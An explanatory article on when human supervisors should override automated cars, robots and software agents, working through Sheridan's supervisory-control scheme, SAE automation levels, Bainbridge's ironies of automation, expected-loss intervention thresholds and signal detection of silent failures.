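# Human supervision of autonomous vehicles and robots: when operators should intervene

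## The supervisor's job and the decision it contains

In supervisory control, a machine controls a vehicle, robot or industrial process from moment to moment while a person sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes when necessary. A driver whose car steers itself along a motorway is one such supervisor. Suppose the car is travelling at 110 km/h when the driver sees a line of cones closing its lane 300 metres ahead, about ten seconds away. The car has not slowed or signalled. Its software may have registered the cones and be about to change lanes, or it may have missed them, and the driver cannot yet tell which. The driver can take the wheel at once or watch for another second or two to find out. Operators of drones, delivery robots and driverless taxis face similar choices, and engineers and psychologists were studying the problem decades before self-steering cars went on sale.

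### What a supervisor does

The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing people. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, had worked on the idea since the 1960s, and Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) explained the analogy in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*. A boss gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. A computer can do the staff's job. In the strict sense of the term, the computer must also close the control loop by itself, which means it senses its surroundings, acts, senses the result and corrects, with only a blanket authorisation from the person. A car that holds its lane does this many times a second.

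Sheridan and Hennessy divided the supervisor's work into five functions. Planning means deciding what the machine should do and when to shut it down, as when a driver chooses to use the system on a particular stretch of road. Instructing means giving the machine the plan, which the driver does by setting a speed and a following distance. Monitoring means watching whether the automatic operation is satisfactory and adjusting its settings. Intervening means interrupting automatic control, either to stop one task and start another or to handle an emergency manually. Learning means using experience to plan better, so a driver who has seen the car handle cones badly switches the system off before the next roadworks. The supervisor alternates between monitoring and adjusting at very short intervals, but may not use the lessons of one drive to change the plan until another day.

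An intervention, or override, is any act by which the supervisor replaces or changes what the machine would otherwise have done. A supervisor can intervene without taking direct control. Sheridan and Hennessy gave the example of a lift operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the "door open" button, which reverses the closing doors and leaves everything else automatic. A takeover is an intervention in which the person assumes direct control, as the driver does by steering around the cones. The boundary between intervention and monitoring is a little blurred. Lowering the set speed counts as a small adjustment in Sheridan and Hennessy's scheme, but it is effectively an intervention if the driver does it because the car seems about to fail.

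Machines also vary in how much they do before consulting a person. Researchers still use a ten-step scale that came from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. At step 1 the machine offers no help. At step 2 it offers a full set of options, at step 3 a short list, and at step 4 a single suggestion. At step 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at step 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At step 7 it acts and then informs the person. At step 8 it informs the person only on request, and at step 9 only if its own program calls for it. At step 10 it acts without regard to the person.

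The important change for a supervisor comes between steps 5 and 6. At step 5 the machine waits for approval, so it doesn't act if the supervisor is inattentive, whereas from step 6 upwards it acts anyway. A single car can combine both arrangements. BMW's motorway assistant steers continuously without asking but changes lanes only after the driver's gaze confirms the manoeuvre, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026).

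The scale lists degrees of involvement but gives no guidance on when a person should step in or back off again. Dekker and Woods (1999) pointed out this gap in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, an article on air traffic control.

### Level 2 and Level 3 in cars

Road vehicles are commonly classified on a different scale, from the engineering society SAE International. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), and Levels 2 and 3 matter most for a human supervisor. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed at the same time, but the person is still driving. SAE International's one-page chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), states, "You must constantly supervise". At Level 3, the person is not driving while the feature is on, but must drive when the feature requests it.

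The levels differ in the kind of attention they assume. SAE International's *J3016* (2018), an earlier edition of the full standard, uses a fire alarm to distinguish monitoring from receptivity. A person can be receptive to the alarm, meaning able to notice it and respond, without watching it. A Level 3 user needs only to be receptive. If a tie rod breaks and the car lurches to the left, the user should feel it and act, but SAE does not expect the user to notice if the glass drops out of a wing mirror.

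A takeover request, the machine's signal for the person to assume control, therefore has a different role at each level. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), published jointly by ISO and SAE International, requires a Level 3 system to be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. In one example, similar to the case of the cones, a traffic-jam system meets a crash scene it cannot handle and issues a request, and the person drives around the wreckage. If nobody responds, some vehicles will stop in the lane. At Level 2, the driver is responsible for dealing with the cones as soon as they are visible and can infer nothing from the absence of a warning. A weakness of Level 3 is that a silent failure, one that comes without warning, may give a receptive person nothing to respond to.

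These levels describe the role the design assigns to each party, not how each party behaves. ISO and SAE International note that a driver who fails to watch the road is neglecting the role of driver but still has it, so a car can be at Level 2 with nobody supervising it.

Level 2 is also spreading. S&P Global reports that BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series this year and expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with the S-Class and EQS, because the systems were expensive, worked only in narrow conditions and made the manufacturer liable while they were on. Carmakers are replacing them with what the industry calls "Level 2+" systems, which are often hands-free but leave the driver responsible. *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model* (Huang, 2026) describes these systems as mimicking Level 3 performance. This makes the supervisor's job awkward,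 because the driver has the same duty to watch a car that seems to need little watching.

### Three places to supervise from

The driver in the seat has the best view of any supervisor. They see the road through the windscreen and feel a pull on the steering or a change in the brakes before any display could report it. But they also have the least time to act, because a car at motorway speed covers 30 metres every second.

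A remote operator in charge of one machine sees only what its cameras and sensors send, and both pictures and commands arrive late. Supervisory control partly makes up for the delay because the machine makes the fast corrections itself and the operator sends only instructions. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) describes the two remote jobs that SAE defines for road vehicles. A remote driver does the whole driving task, while a remote assistant helps a stuck automated vehicle continue its trip. The assistant's job is usually less hurried, because a Level 4 vehicle must be able to come to a stable stop without human help. A driverless taxi might stop short of the cones and send a query, and the assistant could spend half a minute working out a route while the traffic behind waits. The industry now treats remote assistance as a distinct occupation, and the Automated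 Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2026) has published guidance on how to train, qualify and assess remote assistants.

A supervisor of several machines cannot watch them all. Sheridan and Hennessy expected one person and one coordinating computer to serve many subordinate systems, and they accepted that the person could not be aware of everything happening at once. The supervisor mostly sees summaries and alerts. Dekker and Woods studied an extreme version, a 1990s proposal to let aircraft choose their own routes while air traffic controllers stepped in only for exceptional situations. The controller might have plenty of time to deal with any single aircraft, but it was difficult to know which one needed attention.

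### Four outcomes

In all three settings, the supervisor decides at a given moment whether to intervene or leave the machine in control. The right choice depends on whether the machine is going to fail, which the supervisor does not control.

| | The machine would have failed | The machine would have coped |
|---|---|---|
| **Supervisor intervenes** | Needed intervention | Unnecessary intervention |
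| **Supervisor leaves it in control** | Missed intervention | Correctly leaving the machine alone |

If the software has missed the cones and the driver steers around them, the intervention was needed. If the driver waits and the car hits the roadworks, the driver has missed a needed intervention. If the car was half a second from changing lanes itself, grabbing the wheel was unnecessary and letting the car merge would have been correct.

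The labels depend on what the machine would have done without intervention, not on how the episode ended. A driver who brakes too late and hits the cones anyway has still made a needed intervention, though it failed. The supervisor often never learns which label applies, because once the driver has taken the wheel, nobody can observe what the car would have done. A needed intervention and an unnecessary one can therefore look and feel identical. Missed interventions are easier to recognise because they tend to end in damage.

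Reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other. A driver who overrides at every doubt will rarely miss a failure but will make many unnecessary interventions, and a driver who waits for certainty will do the opposite. Which error is worse depends on the stakes, so a supervisor has to compare the expected loss from each choice, which is the average of its possible losses weighted by their probabilities. People do not always balance the two errors in a way that suits the stakes. Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse", and it can lead to monitoring failures and so to missed interventions.

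### Anomalies and exceptions

Because the supervisor cannot see the machine's future, the decision to intervene has to rely on some present sign. Dekker and Woods argued that treating anything unusual as that sign confuses anomalies with exceptions. They define an anomaly as behaviour of the underlying process that departs from the standard or from what people expect, and an exception as a judgement about how well the agents in charge are handling the situation, or will handle it. Two aircraft on converging paths are an anomaly, but if the crews have seen each other and are already turning away, there is no exception and the controller does not need to intervene.

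Only an exception calls for intervention. Two cases in SAE International's 2018 standard show why, although SAE offered them for another purpose. In both, a faulty brake caliper makes a car pull to the left in stop-and-go traffic. The fault needs a person only in the Level 2 car, where the driver notices the drift and corrects it. In the Level 4 car, the automated system recognises the deviation, corrects it and goes into a restricted "limp-home" mode.

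For the driver approaching the cones, the decision to intervene depends on whether the car is responding to the closed lane by slowing, indicating or beginning to move over, not on the closure alone. Dekker and Woods also counted as exceptions situations in which the agents are coping now but may be unable to cope as things develop. A car that has slowed for the cones but can't move over because a lorry is alongside could be in that position.

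This distinction can be hard to apply. A device can detect many anomalies by checking a measurement, such as the distance to an obstacle, against a limit. To detect an exception, someone has to predict what the machine will do next, and the machine may give little sign of what that will be. Dekker and Woods recall a 1976 report on the Hoogovens steelworks, where supervisors of newly automated plant could barely see the automatic process at work. They did not know how a manual correction would interact with any the controls were already making, and they often let anomalies escalate. In cars, the software that should correct a deviation may also have caused it, a problem that mostly does not arise in air traffic control. A car drifting towards the verge on an empty road is therefore both an anomaly and a probable exception.

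So a supervisor has to work out what state the system is in before deciding whether it needs help. That requires knowledge of the road, the machine and how it usually behaves, and automation tends to weaken that knowledge in all three areas.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about chemical plants, power stations and flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) began with the designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and tries to automate as much of the operator's work as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, including rare and difficult cases, and loses the easy ones that used to provide practice. Later writers have applied her argument to almost every kind of automation.

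Bainbridge described the damage to several kinds of skill. An experienced process operator changes a plant's output in a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent months monitoring may have become a novice again. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, because people retrieve best what they use often. Operators also need to know what the process is doing at the moment they take over. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for this. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no such period, and because the process is probably misbehaving, that person needs to be more skilled and less busy than average.

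Designers install an automatic system because it does the job better than a person, then ask a person to check that it is doing the job properly. If the computer processes more factors than a human can, and does so faster, the human cannot verify its decisions as they happen. Bainbridge thought a person could at most judge whether the results looked acceptable.

She argued from other people's studies and from industrial experience, and ran no experiment to test her argument. Parts of it fit cars only loosely. Most drivers still drive by hand a lot, so their skills probably fade less than a plant operator's, and a road scene takes far less than a quarter of an hour to absorb. A remote assistant who rarely handles a vehicle may be closer to her case. Even so, Baxter, Rooksby, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, looked at three fields that depend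 heavily on technology and concluded that speed and reliability had improved but the ironies remained.

Bainbridge's remedies included regular spells of manual control and practice on simulators. She remarked that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, have since suggested that training, procedures and design can themselves enlarge the problem they address. Where a process can fail within a few seconds and without warning, Bainbridge wrote, it needs a reliable automatic response "whatever the investment needed", and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build it. Level 2 automation still relies on the driver to act, though a driver who has stopped watching may get none of the warning that a watchful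 driver gets from the road ahead.

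## Comparing the expected loss of overriding and of leaving the machine alone

A driver who watches the road closely can still be unsure whether to override the car. One way to decide is to pick the choice with the smaller expected loss. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the difficulty is in finding the numbers to use.

### Choosing who should respond to failures

Designers face a version of this problem when they decide whether a person or an automatic device should detect failures. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a criterion for choosing between them. It uses the rates at which each one misses real failures and raises false alarms. It also uses the costs of wrong decisions, the benefits of right ones and the prior probability of failure, meaning how common failures are before anyone looks for signs of one. The method closely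 resembles signal detection theory, which also treats misses and false alarms as separate errors. The costs, benefits and prior probability are the same for the person and the device, so the two differ only in their error rates.

These inputs lead to a short calculation. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected loss per occasion for either candidate is

f × m × (cost of a miss) + (1 − f) × a × (cost of a false alarm)

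where f is the prior probability of failure, m the candidate's miss rate and a its false-alarm rate. The candidate with the lower figure should get the job.

In an invented example, a miss carries a loss of 1000 and a false alarm a loss of 20. The automatic device misses 1% of failures and gives a false alarm on 5% of normal occasions, while the person misses 20% and gives a false alarm on 1%. If one occasion in a thousand involves a failure, the expected loss is about 1.0 for the device and 0.4 for the person, so the person is the better choice despite missing far more failures. If one occasion in a hundred involves a failure, the expected loss is about 1.1 for the device and 2.2 for the person, so the device is better. The preference changes at a failure rate of about one in 240, so a designer who knows only the error rates can't choose between them.

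In extreme cases, either the operator or the machine is so accurate that the other's opinion makes no difference. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes an example from a milk-processing plant. An alert tells the control-room operator that a container is empty and ready for cleaning, and the operator can start the cleaning or go and look. An unnecessary inspection costs 750 Israeli shekels, and cleaning a container that still holds milk costs 5,040. When the operator agrees with the alert, the chance that the container holds milk is only 0.00003, so the expected cost is almost 750 shekels for inspecting and less than one shekel for cleaning. Even an operator who suspects a false alert should start the cleaning, because the alert is so much more reliable than the operator's own judgement.

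Most vehicles offer no such certainty, and error rates change. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, pointed out that people who are better than a machine at some function may lose that advantage when tired or short of time. He argued that designers should decide who does what and when, and used an airliner's take-off to show how quickly the answer can change.

If an engine fails on the runway, the crew must either abandon the take-off or continue and make an emergency landing. Under the standard rule, the crew should stop only if the aircraft has not yet reached V1, a decision speed that varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions. They have one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide and begin to stop. In Inagaki's model, the alert can be false, the pilot can misread the situation or hesitate, and the loss from a wrong or late decision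 depends on the circumstances. He compared the expected losses after an alert and found that the pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1. When it is almost at V1, the computer should have authority if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has failed. Between these speeds, the better choice depends on the situation.

Inagaki also considered a simpler remedy. Cockpit displays show "Engine failure", which implies stopping before V1 and continuing after it, so he suggested showing "Go" or "Abort" instead. In his experiments with Takae and Moray, however, decisions were less accurate with the better display alone than when authority switched between pilot and computer. Inagaki and Sheridan later argued in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems* (2012) that the common principle that a human must always have final authority is correct only in some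 contexts. The take-off result is a proof about a model, so it depends on the model's assumptions about alerts and pilots, but it does show that a few seconds can change whether the pilot or the computer should have authority.

### The supervisor's threshold

A supervisor of a self-steering car has to decide at a given moment whether to intervene. Four quantities are enough for a basic rule. Let p be the probability that the machine fails if left alone, and L the loss if nobody averts the failure. Let c be the loss that any intervention itself causes, and h the probability that an intervention does not avert a real failure.

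Leaving the machine alone has an expected loss of pL. Intervening costs c for certain. If the machine was going to fail, there is also a chance h that the loss happens anyway, so the total is c + phL. Intervening is better when pL is greater than c + phL. Subtracting phL from both sides leaves pL(1 − h) > c, and dividing by L(1 − h) gives the threshold:

p > c / (L(1 − h))

The supervisor can expect to prevent a loss of pL(1 − h) by intervening. Intervening is worthwhile when this is greater than the loss that intervening causes.

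Suppose the driver approaching the cones puts the loss from a crash at L = 1000 and the loss from taking over at c = 20. The second loss is whatever the driver gives up even when all goes well, such as a smooth ride. The units don't matter, because the threshold depends on c and L only through their ratio. If the driver is alert and has plenty of room, h might be 0.01, and the threshold is 20/990, or about 0.020. If the driver has looked up late and has only an even chance of avoiding the cones, h is 0.5 and the threshold is 20/500, or 0.040, so this driver needs stronger evidence that the car is going to fail.

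Both thresholds are low, so even justified interventions will often turn out to be unnecessary. A driver who intervenes whenever p is just above 0.02 will do so unnecessarily about 49 times out of 50, which would look like nervousness to a passenger. But the total loss from fifty interventions is 1000, about the same as the loss from the single crash they prevent. A high rate of unnecessary interventions is therefore poor evidence of bad judgement unless one also knows the stakes.

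The rule also assumes that a failed intervention doesn't reduce the loss. But a driver who brakes too late to avoid the cones may still hit them more slowly. The formula can include this if h is the share of the loss that the supervisor expects to remain after intervening. If late braking would halve the damage, h is 0.5 even though a collision is certain.

### When taking over creates a new hazard

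The comparison so far assumes that every intervention does a fixed amount of harm. But a driver who grabs the wheel can swerve into a lorry, and a pilot who disconnects the autopilot can mishandle the aircraft. *Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, a review of 38 failures in aviation, other transport, industry and elsewhere, cites a 2004 book by Degani for the lesson that disengaging automation in an emergency has sometimes led to disaster because the manual recovery was wrong or too slow. Leaving the automation engaged has also led to disaster, because it was not robust enough to cope.

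Let q be the probability that the takeover causes an additional accident, with the same loss L as the accident the driver is trying to prevent. The expected loss of intervening becomes c + qL + phL, and the threshold rises to (c + qL) / (L(1 − h)). If one takeover in a hundred causes such an accident, the threshold goes from 0.020 to 0.030 for the driver with h = 0.01, and from 0.040 to 0.060 for the driver with h = 0.5. This small hazard raises the threshold by half because the driver runs the risk on every takeover, including the unnecessary ones.

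The supervisor can often reduce this hazard by choosing a milder action. Suppose easing off the accelerator adds a loss of only 5 and creates no new danger, but leaves 40% of the expected loss in place if the car has missed the cones. At p = 0.015, the expected loss is 15 for leaving the car alone, 11 for easing off and about 30 for steering around the cones, so easing off is best. At p = 0.1, the figures are 100, 45 and 31, so the driver should steer. With more than two options, there is no single threshold for intervening, and the supervisor has to compare the expected loss of each. A mild action may also give the driver time to learn more, a benefit these figures don't include.

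### Whether the person can improve the outcome

A high chance of failure justifies an intervention only if the person can make the outcome better. The comparison below uses the same L = 1000 and c = 20 and assumes no new hazard.

| Situation | p | h | Expected loss if left alone | Expected loss of intervening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight doubt, good chance of averting a failure | 0.03 | 0.01 | 30 | 20.3 |
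| Slight doubt, even chance | 0.03 | 0.5 | 30 | 35 |
| Probable failure, even chance | 0.9 | 0.5 | 900 | 470 |
| Probable failure, almost no chance | 0.9 | 0.99 | 900 | 911 |

The supervisor should intervene in the first case, where the car will probably cope, and leave the machine alone in the last, where it will probably crash. When h is above 0.98, the threshold is greater than 1, so no probability of failure is high enough to justify intervening. This could be true for a remote driver whose commands arrive a second late if the robot is half a second from a kerb.

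The last row shouldn't discourage a driver from braking, though. Its two figures differ by only 11, so a hopeless attempt does little harm here. In a real emergency, a driver can rarely tell whether h is 0.99 or 0.9, and at 0.9 braking would be well worth attempting. Hopeless interventions do serious harm when they are themselves dangerous or take the supervisor away from a machine that could still be helped.

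The value of h also depends on what else the person is doing. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) models an automated system that classifies a batch of tasks and can refer some of them to a human operator for a fee. The system compares the expected loss from its own decision with the expected loss from the operator's, which depends on the operator's task load. It can't know in advance what the operator would decide, so it has to estimate this. A car could therefore have the same p in two situations but warrant a remote assistant's help only when the assistant is not already busy.

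### A test on software agents

If p were enough to decide, a monitor that predicted failure accurately would also intervene at the right times. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Calibration Is Not Control*, using AI agents built on language models rather than vehicles. They ran their main experiments in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. There, unlike on a road, the researchers could return to the same moment and try every option.

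They replayed an agent's run up to a chosen point and then ran three continuations, in which the agent carried on, an expert took over, or the run stopped. They scored each continuation on its outcome, with penalties for intervening and for each further step, and stopping scored zero. A decision's regret is the best of the three scores minus its own.

Zhang and colleagues then built a monitor that predicted a single number from 26 features of the run so far and chose an action by comparing that number with two thresholds. They trained one version on whether the agent would fail if it carried on, and a second on the value of handing over to the expert. Both versions used the same features, type of model and method of setting the thresholds. Across 26 runs of the experiment, average regret was 0.513 with the failure labels and 0.094 with the intervention labels. In another eight runs, which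 mostly tested points in the middle of a task, the averages were 0.295 and 0.098, respectively.

The rest of the system stayed the same, so the difference must come from what the monitor learned to predict. A monitor that learned only whether the expert would succeed, which is close to learning 1 − h, also did well, with a regret of 0.124 in the main experiment. This is because, among cases with a predicted failure score above 0.7, handing over was the best action in 46% and quitting in 48%, and the score did not separate the two groups.

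Making the probabilities more accurate did not solve the problem. A standard correction to a related score, the agent's confidence, cut the average gap between predicted and actual rates from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318. The correction changes the cases' scores but not their order, so a threshold can divide the cases only in the same ways as before.

The advantage also held in a more realistic test on 300 new tasks, where GPT-5.4, a stronger model, replaced the perfect expert. A system that intervened when it predicted failure handed over in 48% of the tasks and succeeded in 37%. A system that learned from the results of interventions and read the features directly handed over in 35% and succeeded in 45%. Handing over in every task led to success in only 40%, which suggests that some handovers caused failures in tasks the weaker agent would have completed.

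We can infer little from these figures about how large the effect would be in a car. On ScienceWorld, another interactive environment, the gain was much smaller, and on two sets of reasoning questions it was small or indistinguishable from zero. The main result also depends partly on the option to quit, since many of the large losses came from calling in an expert on a task that nobody could rescue. In a car, the nearest equivalent to quitting is a controlled stop, which can be dangerous on a motorway and certainly doesn't have a value of zero everywhere. The 300-task test also penalized a failure exactly as much as it rewarded a success, whereas a serious crash outweighs a great many completed journeys.

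The general point does carry over, because it follows from the threshold. If h is the same in every situation, p alone can settle the decision. Zhang and colleagues note one such case, in which an intervention always succeeds and the probability of failure is therefore sufficient. For a human supervisor, h varies with speed, distance and attention, so a car that displayed only its own probability of failure would leave out part of what the driver needs to decide.

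### Letting the car make the comparison

A car with cameras facing inward and outward could estimate the driver's condition as well as its own. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro, 2021) presents a scheme that does this for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. The car chooses among modes such as autonomous, manual and an emergency mode in which it stops immediately. The best mode is the one with the highest expected utility, where utility is loss with the sign reversed.

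The car plans a short time ahead, for example five seconds in half-second steps. It forecasts how the road scene will develop and what state the driver will be in. It infers drowsiness and distraction from signs such as blinking and head position, and allows for the effect of outside events, such as an obstacle suddenly appearing. For each mode, it then scores every combination of road scene and driver state, weights the scores by the forecast probabilities and adds them up. The score can include comfort, safety inside and outside the car, fuel, travel time and reaction time.

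Suppose the car forecasts that it will handle the cones poorly. Its best response depends on the driver's condition. If the driver seems alert, manual mode may score best, and the car should ask the driver to take over. If the driver seems to be asleep, h is high and manual mode scores badly, so stopping may be better.

The scheme also issues warnings before a change of mode is necessary. The car's operational design domain is the set of conditions its designers built it to handle. If the probability of leaving that domain within the planning period passes a lower limit, the car gives a standard warning, and if it passes a higher limit, the car gives a critical one. Separate warnings deal with the driver. One natural limit is one half, above which a bad state is more likely than a good one, although a designer could be stricter. If the driver doesn't respond and conditions become too dangerous,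 the car goes into emergency mode.

After a takeover, the car compares the driver's performance with its forecast. It can use these comparisons to estimate how often this driver falls short and adjust later takeover requests, though a poor result may mean that the forecast was too high.

Ríos Insua and colleagues tested the scheme in a simulated case study. It fits the threshold argument well because it compares actions instead of waiting for a risk score to exceed a set value. Its main weakness is that the car estimates its own performance from its own perception of the road. If the software has missed the cones, the forecast omits them too, and autonomous mode looks safe. The scheme also issues warnings about observations that were very unlikely under the forecast, but only after the car has detected something. Drivers therefore still have to judge for themselves whether the car has failed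 silently, which is the central part of their job at Level 2.

### Finding the probabilities and the losses

Drivers approaching roadworks don't calculate p precisely, and designers often lack the figures too. Sheridan raised the same problem in 2002 with an older list of what people and machines each do best. Inagaki quotes him as saying that using the list requires context-dependent data, which "are mostly unavailable".

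For moderate stakes, a rough estimate of p may be enough. The supervisor only needs to know which side of the threshold p is on, and mistakes near the threshold add little expected loss. With a threshold of about 0.020, a driver who leaves the car alone at p = 0.025 accepts an expected loss of 25, compared with about 20 for intervening. At p = 0.5, the same choice has an expected loss of 500. A person who can tell a slight doubt from a serious one will avoid most of the errors that add large expected losses.

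The comparison is harder when the stakes are very high. If the possible loss is a pedestrian's life and L is 1,000,000 on the same scale, the threshold falls to about 0.00002. According to *Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, people judge proportions fairly well except near 0 and 1, and tend to treat probabilities such as one in 100,000 and one in 100 million as the same. A driver can't estimate such a small p by feel. Near a crossing, a fixed instruction such as "cover the brake whenever someone is at the kerb" is likely to work better than estimating p each time. Someone still has to calculate whether the instruction is worthwhile, but they can do so in advance, using data from many journeys.

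People can disagree about the losses even when they have all the facts. An unnecessary takeover annoys the driver, while a cyclist may suffer most of the harm from a missed one. A taxi company pays its remote assistants and also loses money when a car blocks a street. Goodrich and Boer (2000), in *Designing Human-Centered Automation*, treated collision avoidance as a problem with several attributes, including the human operator's own goals and capabilities. Ríos Insua and colleagues combine safety, comfort and travel time in one score, and expect the weight given to each to change between a motorway and a residential street. Calculating such a score doesn't show that the weights are fair.

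Comparing expected losses can show when a disagreement about L matters. If one party sets L at 1,000 and another at 10,000, with c = 20 and h = 0.01, their thresholds for intervening are about 0.020 and 0.002. They will give different advice when p is 0.01, but both will advise intervening when p is 0.2. They need to settle their disagreement only when p falls between the two thresholds.

Minimizing the worst possible loss is a poor rule here, though it might appeal to someone who distrusts all the probabilities. Sheridan and Parasuraman discussed criteria other than expected value, and this one is familiar in decision theory. If an intervention can fail at all, its worst outcome is a loss of c + L, or 1020, while the worst outcome of leaving the machine alone is a loss of 1000. A supervisor who followed the rule strictly would then never intervene, however likely the intervention was to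 succeed. Comparing expected losses avoids that result but requires the probabilities.

Serious failures are also too rare to count easily. If a car has handled 150 similar lane closures without a failure, the statistical rule of three puts the upper limit for p at about 3/150, or 0.02, with 95% confidence. That is just enough evidence to compare p with the threshold in the first example. Lowering the limit to 0.00002 would take about 150,000 closures without a failure, all similar enough to count together and handled by software that had not changed in any important way. Estimating h is no easier, because a driver who seldom takes over in an emergency leaves little record of how well such takeovers go.

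Overriding the machine also prevents anyone from seeing what it would have done. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by replaying the same moment with each action. Engineers can do something similar in a driving simulator by running thousands of lane closures twice, once with the simulated car continuing and once with a simulated driver taking over. The results will be most reliable for failures the engineers thought to include, but carmakers most need a human supervisor for unforeseen failures, which are the hardest to simulate.

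## Detecting a failure that the machine does not report

A driver can apply the threshold for intervening only with some idea of p, the probability of failure. In a silent failure, the car issues no takeover request, so the driver has to judge p from indirect signs, such as the car not slowing for traffic cones.

### Sensitivity and the criterion

Signal detection theory describes how observers pick out a signal from a background that sometimes resembles it. We can model the driver as combining everything suspicious about the car's behaviour into one number, the strength of the evidence for a failure. This number is usually low for a car that will cope and high for one that has missed the cones, but a car that will cope sometimes brakes late and looks worse than it is. Over many approaches, the numbers form two bell-shaped distributions, with the one for failing cars further to the right.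 Where they overlap, the driver can't be sure whether the car is failing.

Two quantities describe the driver's performance. Sensitivity (d′, pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the distributions in standard deviations. When d′ is 0, the evidence is worthless, and when it is 3 or more, the distributions hardly overlap. The criterion is the strength of evidence at which the driver decides "failure" and acts. Lowering it increases both hits, which are failures correctly identified, and false alarms.

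A driver can therefore miss a failure for different reasons. If the driver couldn't see the cones clearly, sensitivity was low, and a better view would help. But a driver who saw them clearly and still assumed the car was working properly had a high criterion, and telling this driver to look harder would achieve little.

The best criterion depends on the losses and on how common failures are. Let p now be the probability of failure before the driver looks for any signs. The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the evidence is if the car is failing than if it is coping. By Bayes' rule, the driver gets the new odds of failure by multiplying the old odds, p/(1 − p), by this ratio. The threshold for intervening, c/(L(1 − h)), is equivalent to odds of c/(L(1 − h) − c), so the driver should intervene when

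likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × c / (L(1 − h) − c)

If the car fails at one lane closure in a thousand, and L = 1000, c = 20 and h = 0.01 as before, the right-hand side is 999 × 20/970. The evidence must therefore be about 20.6 times as likely when the car is failing as when it is not.

### Why rare failures make good cues weak

Suppose the driver relies on a single cue, that the car has not begun to slow by a certain point. The cue appears in 95% of failures and 5% of normal approaches, so its likelihood ratio is 95/5, or 19, which is high but just short of the 20.6 needed.

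In 100,000 approaches, the car fails 100 times, and the cue appears in 95 of those. It also appears in 4,995 of the 99,900 approaches in which the car copes. Only 95 of the 5,090 approaches with the cue, or about 1.9%, are therefore failures, which is just below the threshold for intervening of about 2.0%. The cue raises the probability of failure almost nineteenfold, but from only 0.1%. If the car failed at one closure in a hundred, the same cue would raise the probability to 16%, and the driver should clearly intervene. People can easily mistake the 95% for the chance that the car is failing, and the same mistake makes them overrate warning systems that give false alarms.

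The driver can do better by requiring stronger evidence. If both distributions are normal with equal spread, a cue with these rates has a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.3 and a criterion midway between the two means. In the table, d′ stays the same and only the criterion changes.

| Criterion | Failures caught | False alarms | Expected loss per 1,000 approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | 0% | 0% | 1,000 |
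| Midway between the distributions | 95% | 5% | about 1,080 |
| Best for these losses | 77% | 0.5% | about 360 |
| Always intervene | 100% | 100% | about 20,000 |

A driver who intervenes every time the cue appears does slightly worse than one who never intervenes. Using the best criterion cuts the loss by almost two thirds, even though the driver then misses nearly a quarter of the failures. If the stakes were higher, with L at 100,000, a driver using the best criterion would catch 98% of failures and override the car on about 12% of normal approaches. So when failures are rare and the stakes are moderate, a driver who misses one has not necessarily been careless.

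### How evidence builds up

The calculation assumes that the driver looks only once, but a driver keeps watching. Two independent cues, each with a likelihood ratio of 19, have a combined ratio of 361 and would raise the probability of failure from 0.1% to about 27%. Successive glances at the same car are far from independent, so each one adds less evidence than an independent cue would.

Evidence accumulation models describe how someone watching continuously might decide when to respond. In these models, the observer adds up small perceptual errors, the differences between what they see and what they would see if all were well, and responds when the total reaches a threshold. For braking, the error signal is often looming, the expansion of an object's image as it gets closer. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control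 Driving*, divide the image's rate of expansion by its size to estimate how soon the object will arrive.

Suppose a driver responds when the accumulated sideways error, meaning the error summed over time, reaches 0.8 metre-seconds. If the car drifts at 0.4 metres per second, the driver responds after two seconds, when the car is 0.8 metres off course. If it drifts at 0.1 metres per second, the driver responds after four seconds, when it is only 0.4 metres off course. The driver therefore responds later to a slower failure, but the car is less far off course by then.

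Drivers' expectations also affect how long they take to respond. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) describes work by Piccinini and colleagues in which drivers braked later when cruise control failed silently than when they were driving manually. A model of manual braking could reproduce the delay if it accumulated error more slowly, or if it assumed that drivers ignored the looming they expected the car to deal with. On the second explanation, a driver approaching the cones ignores the looming until the car is clearly later than usual in responding.

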